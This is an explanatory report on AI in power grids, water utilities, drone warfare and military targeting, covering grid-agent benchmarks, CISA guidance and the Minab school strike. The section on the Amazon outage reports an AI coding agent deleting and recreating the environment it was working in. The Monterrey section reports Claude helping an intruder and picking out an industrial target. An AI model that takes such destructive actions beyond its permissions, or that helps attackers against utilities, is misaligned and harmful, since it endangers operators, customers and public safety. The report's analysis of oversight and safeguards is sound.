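The best language model did clearly worse than a one-sentence rule. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely between versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. It was better at finding at least one very bad case. The worst pair it checked was on average 96% as severe as the actual worst pair.

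Some of the failures were mundane. Mistral-Nemo used only 28 of its 80 checks on average. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs, and unreported dangers don't help an operator. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for shifting generation between power stations. A script that used the tool reduced the severity of the worst cases by about 8%.

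Mylonas and colleagues are particularly concerned about "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent treats a dangerous situation as secure without calculations to support it. In a control room this is usually a more serious mistake than a false alarm, because it can black out a city, while a false alarm may waste an engineer's afternoon. Their false-safe rate needs careful reading, though, because it counts 52 pairs as dangerous and the report has room for only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 32.

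Newer models would probably score higher, and Mylonas and colleagues don't present their results as a final ranking. But the comparison with the script is a good reason not to let a language model choose which failures to check when a simple, predictable method is available. The model could explain the results of the checks afterwards.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes a real grid difficult to operate. It models overloaded lines and disconnected parts of the grid, but not voltage limits, detailed generator limits, or possible changes in a line's emergency rating after a failure. It omits faulty sensors and the pressure of making a decision within two minutes while phones are ringing.

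Voltage on a power grid can be too high even when every line is within its limit. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) uses 39 failure scenarios on three standard grids to compare a language model that proposes a repair in one step with an agent that proposes a repair, simulates it and tries again if a problem remains. In one example, the agent disconnected a line, found that the voltage was too high at two points, and turned down the generator settings. A simulation of line flows alone would have missed the voltage problem.

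*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps between tests and real operating requirements in power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks. It calls for graded certification like the kind aviation and car safety engineers use. That seems sensible, since a tool that drafts maintenance reports doesn't need the same proof of safety as one that opens a switch.

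### The outage at Amazon

An outage at Amazon, the cause of which is disputed, gives some idea of what can happen when an AI agent has permission to act. In December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud computing business failed for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to the report, the agent decided to delete the environment it was working on and recreate it.

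Amazon blamed user error, not AI error. It said an employee had broader access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a person typing commands. It stressed that the outage affected a single service in part of mainland China.

Both accounts can be true. The agent made a bad choice, and its excessive permissions let it carry that choice out. If the agent had been allowed only to recommend the deletion, an engineer could have refused. The lesson for a utility is to limit what an agent can do, even if its recommendations have been good so far. The label also matters because if companies record every such case as user error, regulators will count very few AI incidents.

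### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners, which include the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology generally, including power and water, and has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Utilities should learn its particular risks, find out how suppliers develop it securely, and train their staff.
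2. **Consider whether to use AI in operational technology.** An established tool may do the job with less added complexity. Utilities should also ask suppliers what AI their products contain and whether operators can turn it off.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Somebody must be responsible for the system, and testing should start away from live equipment and continue after installation.
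4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Operators should monitor the AI, take part in critical decisions, and know how to bypass or replace it when it fails.

One hazard in the guidance is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. If a water company trains its chlorine-dosing software on data from river water and then switches to a reservoir during a drought, the software may get the dose slightly wrong every day without triggering an alarm. The agencies recommend setting limits for safe behaviour, monitoring the AI's performance against them, and returning to ordinary automation when it falls short.

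AI can also bypass a safety process, for example if someone tampers with its data or software. The agencies therefore advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They acknowledge that a problem can grow before the operator notices it, so where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using thresholds or separate sensors to bring in a person. Their strongest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

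False alarms also weaken human oversight. Suppose a generator develops a serious fault on one day in 1,000, and a monitoring system catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, it will raise about ten false alarms and one real one. An operator who has checked ten alarms and found nothing may not hurry to check the next. The agencies therefore ask utilities to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, as a 1% error rate can sound low even when about ten out of eleven alarms are false.

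A slower risk is that people who rely on AI to run a plant forget how to run it without AI, which leaves no safe fallback when the software fails. In July 2026, hackers attacked the controllers of at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The utilities responded by shutting down the control computers and sending staff to operate the equipment by hand, Homeland Security Newswire reported. Whether or not AI played any part in the attack, a utility with nobody left who knew how to work the pumps would have had to choose between compromised controls and no water.

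Manual operation also has an advantage over the robotaxi companies' remote help. If forty utilities lose the same software on the same night, each can use its own staff, provided it has enough trained people. But the guidance addresses each utility separately. It also imposes no obligations, so a small water company with a tight budget could agree with all four principles and change nothing. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets legal duties for some infrastructure AI.

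### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Safeguards against accidents don't always protect against attacks. The single-failure rule works partly because two unrelated components rarely fail at the same moment. An attacker can try to make them fail together, and can time the attack for the hottest day of the year.

The clearest documented case of AI helping an intruder look for a utility's operational technology comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit Security recovered material from the campaign and asked a second security company, Dragos, to examine the intrusion at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the company's findings from more than 350 files, most of them malicious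 scripts that AI had written.

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, including planning and writing tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen material and write up results in Spanish. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January. Claude then identified one computer there as connected to the industrial side and rated it an important target, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in operational technology.

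The attempt to go further failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational systems that control the pumps and water. It also found that the AI had used familiar methods and added no new ability to attack industrial equipment. The AI did cut work that would usually take days or weeks to hours, and it had enough general knowledge to recognise what the computer was for.

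Dragos stresses that Claude identified the target independently. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* adds that the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude found the industrial connection, and then decided to use it and told Claude to try to get in.

OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and that the company had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). It also pointed out that security teams do similar analysis for legitimate reasons. This part of the misuse is hard to block because summarising files from a hacked network looks much the same whether the user is an attacker or an investigator.

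Dragos sells security services for industrial systems, so it stands to gain from its conclusion that utilities need better monitoring of their control networks. That is no reason to dismiss its evidence, and its finding that the AI brought no new industrial capability runs against its commercial interest. Dragos also wrote that it does not currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger.

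### Why engineering knowledge has limited attacks

Damaging the equipment that an industrial network controls takes a different skill from breaking into the network. It requires some understanding of the machinery, and few hackers have years of experience working in a water plant.

Help Net Security compares two attacks on targets in Israel. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The makers of malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants evidently also wanted to do damage but did not know how. They left the part meant to control the equipment largely unfinished, and a programming error made the malware delete itself before it did anything.

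Attackers' lack of engineering knowledge gives utilities only limited protection. The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 were simple, yet utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, with effects that included flooding and lost pressure, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Interrupting a service for a few hours apparently takes much less expertise than wrecking a particular machine, so attackers' lack of knowledge has probably prevented more wrecked machines than brief interruptions.

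AI could reduce this protection, because language models have been trained on many engineering manuals. The Monterrey intrusion is evidence that AI can already help an outsider recognise what is worth attacking. The intrusion never got as far as physical damage, so it doesn't show whether AI can tell an attacker how to cause it.

More recent tests suggest that models are getting better at planning attacks. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. Three produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others, which Frenos classed as frontier models, succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The strongest foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36%, and its developer can't ban a user who runs a private copy.

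Frenos also has an interest in the subject, and it didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. The models wrote plans but didn't carry them out on working equipment, where old machinery and alert staff could spoil them. On the other hand, Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better supporting software could have raised the scores. The tests give good reason to expect that less knowledgeable attackers will get further than they used to, but how often they will break something is much less certain.

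Both dangers, bad advice and attack, can involve false data. Mondaq reports that CISA has described intruders at American facilities who altered the readings on operators' screens and disabled alarms. A dangerous plan can pass a physics calculation based on false readings, and a careful operator who relies on those readings can also approve it. The December guidance recommends training staff to confirm the AI's output with a separate sensor or their own senses, which works whether the wrong number comes from a drifting model or an intruder.

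## Drones in Ukraine that complete an attack without an operator

In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts a drone off from its operator before an attack is finished, and software on the drone completes it. In a control room, by contrast, the usual danger is that a person approves the software's advice without checking it. It is harder to establish whether drones also choose what to attack, though the evidence became much stronger in the summer of 2026.

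### The stages of an attack

In any drone attack, a person or software has to search an area, recognise what is there, choose a target, approach it and strike. With an ordinary piloted drone, a soldier watching live video does all of this. Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight, takes over the approach and the strike.

In a manufacturer's demonstration of a drone that can complete an attack without an operator, the pilot finds a moving truck on the video feed and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software takes over flying the drone. The manufacturer gave the demonstration for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

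The last column of this table describes Russian drones that Ukrainian officials recovered in the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026, as the officials understand them:

| Stage | Piloted drone | With terminal guidance | Zaporizhzhia drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Software, near a place a person programmed |
| Recognise | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with help from software | Software |
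| Choose | Pilot | Pilot | A person chooses the site, software the object |
| Approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software |

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's forces use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. In RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* (2026), an arms makers' council said only that an operator makes this decision in most combat systems.

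The pilot's approval can be out of date by the time the drone hits. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and the drone flies at 100 km/h, it takes 36 seconds to reach the target. With the link jammed, nobody can call the drone off if the targeted soldiers surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside them.

### Why jamming moves work onto the drone

The drone's video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out by broadcasting strong signals on the same frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, so the link is likely to fail as the drone nears its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

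Losing the link to the operator matters much less if the software has locked on to the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, so recognition range is important. Bondar reports that it has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. At 300 metres, the drone was already at the edge of the jammed zone.

Even a working link can be slow. Pilots told CSIS about delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

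Terminal guidance doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, which can happen with more powerful jammers that cover large areas. An army can then give up the attack, keep a pilot in control through a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming can't affect, or let software find and choose the target as well. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes the third option, in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone then looks for the target alone. Jamming therefore tends to push armies to automate the final stage of an attack first, then the earlier ones.

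### Fewer drones for each hit

Bondar based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed that self-guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

Suppose each drone hits its target with probability p, regardless of earlier results. The army uses one drone, and with probability 1 − p that drone misses and the army has to start again. The expected number of drones needed for a hit, E, is therefore 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p.

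| Hit rate | Expected drones per hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 70% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.25 |

An increase in the success rate from 10% to 70% is sevenfold. This fits the study's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, but fits less well with the study's claim that strikes are "three to four times more likely to succeed".

How much software that completes the attack improves a drone's success rate depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, uses the higher range as its baseline and reports a rise to about 80% with the software. A skilled pilot already needs only two or three drones per hit, so the software saves roughly half of them. It helps beginners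 far more, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100. If a drone costs $400 (an invented price) and 15% of drones hit their targets, each hit costs about $2,700. With a $100 module on each drone and a 75% hit rate, the cost per hit falls to about $670.

These hit rates are estimates by people who use or sell the technology, and nobody has published a trial that compares the same pilots and targets with and without it. A drone counted as a "hit" will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weak. Using 1/p also assumes that drones fail independently, but a jammer that stops one piloted drone will probably stop the one behind it. Similarly, a new kind of camouflage that fools one self-guided drone will fool every drone running the same model.

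More recently, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported 435,700 strike missions and 188,145 targets hit between September and November 2026, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is about 43 hits per 100 missions, but the figure is hard to compare with the interviews because it covers many kinds of drone and one mission may not mean one drone. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it built that year. The defence ministry now wants computer vision on every drone at the front.

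### Do drones already choose their own targets?

In March 2025 CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the AI wasn't good enough. That June the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, took a similar view in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

As early as 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel did not say whether the drones were operating autonomously at the time or whether they killed anyone.

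Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a more specific claim that New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones with no link to an operator to attack whatever they found in an area near Chasiv Yar. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said piloted drones later flew over and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

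Kokhanovskyy was not present at the attacks, and no recording of them exists, according to Obozrevatel's *Разработанный украинцами ИИ впервые в истории самостоятельно принял решение* (2026). Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living. His account may well be true, but he is relaying what other people inferred from the bodies.

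Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test and prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. The defence ministry openly promotes terminal guidance, so the ban presumably applies only to software that chooses the target. Ukraine has loosened even that restriction. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, has said that the country is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

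*«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator") was published in October 2026 by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. It quotes a soldier who says that the AI detects a target a kilometre away and puts a square on it, when the soldier may not see it at all. This is good evidence that the software recognises targets at long range, but it doesn't show that the software decides whether to attack them, because a pilot may still make that decision.

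### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). A small drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials said that a person had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that software then picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

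Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas. The drone from the fatal strike was in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so experts could see its stored images of the terrain and, they said, the types of target in its code.

The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so outsiders have to rely on officials of a country at war with Russia to know what its computer contained.

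Even if the officials are right about everything, this is a less clear example of a machine choosing whom to kill than the headlines suggest. A person chose the petrol station, much as an officer chooses the building for a self-steering missile. Picking out the propane tank is a bit like picking a window in that building, though it leaves more to the software. The drone also hit a wall, so a navigation error may have killed people whom neither the programmer nor the software had chosen. The test near Chasiv Yar would be a much clearer example, but the evidence for it is far weaker.

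Sources disagree partly because they define autonomy differently. US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* requires more: one weapon must navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper that Bondar co-wrote, says that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy and that a Russian drone called the V2U comes closest. A few pages later it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" is a lower standard than "end-to-end" autonomy. In late 2026 Bondar was still saying that the technology fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

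Russia has probably deployed autonomous weapons, as the US defines them. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U drone in October 2025, and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes it as identifying and selecting targets independently. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. However, a design's ability to do this does not show that it did so in a particular strike.

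A drone with no antenna can't be flown by radio, but it could still be flying to preset coordinates. To settle a claim like Kokhanovskyy's, investigators would need the instructions a person gave the drone, to see whether they specified a point, a type of object or a whole area. They would also need its recognition software and a log or video of what it selected just before impact. This evidence should come from the drone used in the fatal attack, and experts from outside the two armies should examine it. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone working without a data link may leave no operator's log or video feed, so the onboard computer matters most. Ukrainian officials say they could read the computer from the fatal strike in Zaporizhzhia, and unexploded drones can at least show what their type was built to do.

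### A recogniser that is right 95% of the time

Letting software choose people as targets is risky even if the software is very accurate. In an invented example, a town has 20 combatants and 980 civilians, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly.

If targeting software correctly classifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians, and it scans 1,000 people of whom 20 are combatants, it will flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians. This means 72% of the people it flags are civilians. As with false alarms in a control room, the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because real targets are rare.

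In general, if a share b of the people are combatants and the software is right with probability a for everyone, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If the software classifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians correctly, most of the people it flags are civilians whenever fewer than 1 person in 20 is a combatant. In a trench system where 900 of 1,000 people are combatants, the same software flags 855 combatants and 5 civilians, so fewer than 1% of those flagged are civilians. An army could test a drone at the front, find that it almost never picks a civilian, and then use it in a town where most of the people it picks are civilians.

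Accuracy also depends on the type of target. Tanks look different from anything civilians drive, so the software might wrongly flag only one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Among 20 tanks and 980 civilian vehicles, it would then flag 19 tanks and about one civilian vehicle. Telling a soldier from a farmer in a green jacket is much harder, and a camera may not be able to tell that a soldier is trying to surrender. One Ukrainian company's software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, according to CSIS, but correctly recognising a minivan doesn't show who is inside.

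Real figures for this calculation are scarce. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its Avengers system detects 70% of enemy equipment in drone video, but does not give its false alarm rate, which matters more than the detection rate when most of what a drone films is civilian. The same calculation applies to targeting software that waits for human approval, except that a person has a chance to catch the 49 mistakes.

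Better recognition also can't protect civilians when hitting the intended target would endanger them. At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, software that identified every propane tank correctly would still have sent explosives towards civilians.

### Lives saved and lives put at risk

Ukraine's main argument for these drones is that it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Fedorov said robots should fight wherever possible because this was "the way to save the lives of our soldiers", according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP that AI was a matter of survival. A single strike by a piloted drone can require three to six people, CSIS reports, and the other side hunts drone pilots.

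That is a strong case for remote control and terminal guidance, which already keep infantry away from the fighting and reduce the number of attempts, but a weaker one for letting software choose the target. Letting software choose also allows an army to use fewer pilots and attack where no link works.

Some supporters also expect better accuracy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, says in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer can detect a target sooner than a human. Some experts tell Kramer that future weapons should be required to have AI, because an artillery shell can't identify what it is about to hit. A drone that can recognise a bus and turn away is probably better than a shell that can't, but it often replaces a piloted drone, whose operator can also turn away. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*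 (2026) reports that Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says automatic recognition still makes many errors.

The International Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons without a human in the loop, and diplomats have discussed binding rules in Geneva for years. Critics object partly because these weapons are unpredictable. Engineers don't write a trained model's rules line by line, so they can't fully predict what it will do in a situation missing from its training. The expert in UNN's September report, who thinks operators will remain necessary, warns that a drone sent 200 km alone could malfunction on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that military incentives will override human judgements about proportionate force and civilian harm.

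Small Wars Journal adds that when such a weapon kills the wrong person, it may be unclear whether to blame the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. It also warns that opposing swarms could escalate a crisis faster than anyone could intervene. Some Ukrainian commanders object that talk of robotic war is detached from the muddy trenches their soldiers fight in, according to Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* (2026), a Bulgarian version of a New York Times profile.

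In the same profile, Fedorov calls autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and says that countries which have them will be protected. But autonomous weapons are far easier to afford. Few states can build a nuclear weapon, while the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Ruberry (2026) points out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia doesn't sell these computers in Russia, but resellers do. If export controls can't keep them from Russia, they are unlikely to keep them from an armed group. The group would still need working recognition software, which is harder to get than the hardware, but it could copy the software from any unencrypted drone it found that had landed without exploding.

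## The strike on a school in Minab and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles hit a building that people had put on a target list, whereas some drones in Ukraine can finish an attack without an operator. The US military had used AI-enabled software to prepare the list, and its records still described the school as part of a naval base.

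### The building and the attack

Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) uses satellite images to show that the school was once part of the base. In 2013 the building stood inside a compound of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. By October 2016 new walls separated it from the compound, it had its own gates, and two guard posts were gone. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted grounds and walls like those of other schools in the area.

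Air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. School staff started phoning parents at about 10, according to a resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge of the attack. A satellite image shows the school still standing at 10:23, and Iranian officials say the missiles hit at 10:45. Many pupils came from villages outside the city and were still waiting for someone to collect them.

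The strikes also damaged or destroyed at least 12 structures in the compound, the nearest about 74 metres from the school. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an AP report in The Korea Times. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) identifies the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

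Published death tolls differ:

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian authorities | 168 | at least 110 in an early count |
| International Commission of Jurists | at least 175 | not given |

*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the prosecutor's figures, though its breakdown adds up to 155. The mission's count comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) gave its own figure to the UN Human Rights Council. Iran's early count of "at least 110" children was probably a slip, because the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120. Amnesty International had no access to the country and couldn't confirm any total. The mission's count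 is probably the safest to use because it came later and from investigators independent of both governments. The higher totals may include people who died in the compound next door.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture that commanders can use to choose targets and direct operations. The military calls the steps from identifying a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in it. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews.

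According to people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old IRGC label, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site. In past wars, staff needed hours to prepare such lists. The same people told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier press reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public account shows that Claude proposed the school. It might have ranked the site, summarised its file or had nothing to do with it.

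### What the public evidence supports

The evidence is much better for what happened on the ground than for what happened inside the US military:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The school had been separate from the base for years | Satellite images that anyone can buy |
| US missiles hit it | The UN mission, an AP investigation, and testimony from the US commander that the attack "correlated" with a US strike |
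| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Maven's recommended targets included the school | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Claude proposed the school | None |

Other outlets credit the main findings about Maven to Bloomberg News, so their reports probably rest on the same few officials. These officials worked on the inquiry and should know what it found, but they could share only part of it, and outsiders can't check how they chose that part.

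*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry as of 26 November 2026. The inquiry began in March, and officials say it has been all but complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A House bill would make the Pentagon give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of finishing it. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, and giving the report to a committee would not make it public.

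The US hasn't formally accepted responsibility either. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have carried out the strike. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

### Four explanations for the mistake

The simplest explanation for the strike is an outdated record. In 2019 an analyst noted the changes at the site in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to MIDB, the database the military uses to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

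Old imagery is a less convincing explanation than it sounds. The New York Times reported that the images in use were seven years old, which would date them to early 2019. By then the walls had been up for more than two years and the playground already had its markings. If that date is right, the military's images should have been good enough, and the problem was that nobody looked at them closely or acted on what they showed.

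Officials also blame too much trust in the software. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies that its software has been shown to be at fault. It says it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

Palantir may well be right that nothing malfunctioned. If Maven had no such check, it worked as designed, and the staff were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist. Two people familiar with the contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often form their own ideas of what the tools do. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has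 already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. So such a check was evidently possible, though it's unclear whether anyone had asked for one before.

Haste made all of this worse. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left planners only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets, according to The New Indian Express. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

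The last explanation is staffing. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian casualties. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. These reviews were routine but never mandatory, and officials can't say whether one would have caught the mistake.

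All four explanations can be true at once, and the disagreement is mostly about blame. The bad record is the first cause, because a correct one would have kept the school off the target list however rushed the planners were. The other three help explain why nobody caught the error in time.

Some former officers put the responsibility on people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI programme, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career and said he could barely find recruits for it as early as 2017. David Petraeus, another retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, though he was giving his own assessment, not reporting evidence.

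They have some historical support. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators later blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such mistakes. If 1% of the entries in a database are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will attack about one wrong site each day, and one that strikes 1,000 will attack about ten.

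### Minutes of review per target

No public source gives the number of people who reviewed the first day's targets or the time they spent, so the staffing in this example is invented. If r reviewers each work h hours and divide n targets between them, the average time for each target is

60 × r × h / n minutes.

For 1,000 targets and 12-hour shifts, this gives:

| Reviewers | One day of work | Four days of work |
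|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 2.4 hours |

If two people have to examine every target, these times halve. A commander who must personally approve the whole list (top row) has less than three minutes per target, even with four days and no other duties. That is enough time to read a summary but not to question it.

By the same arithmetic, the staff cuts could make civilian-harm reviews take much longer. If a specialist needs half an hour per target, reviewing a thousand targets takes 500 hours. Working 12-hour days, a team of ten could finish in a little over four days, while one person would need about six weeks.

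These are averages, and a sensible reviewer would spend much less time on a missile launcher photographed that morning than on an old building at the edge of a town. More time wouldn't have been enough without better evidence. Earlier reviews of the Minab site apparently took place in peacetime, yet reviewers left the entry unchanged.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with winning. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was reportedly telling the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

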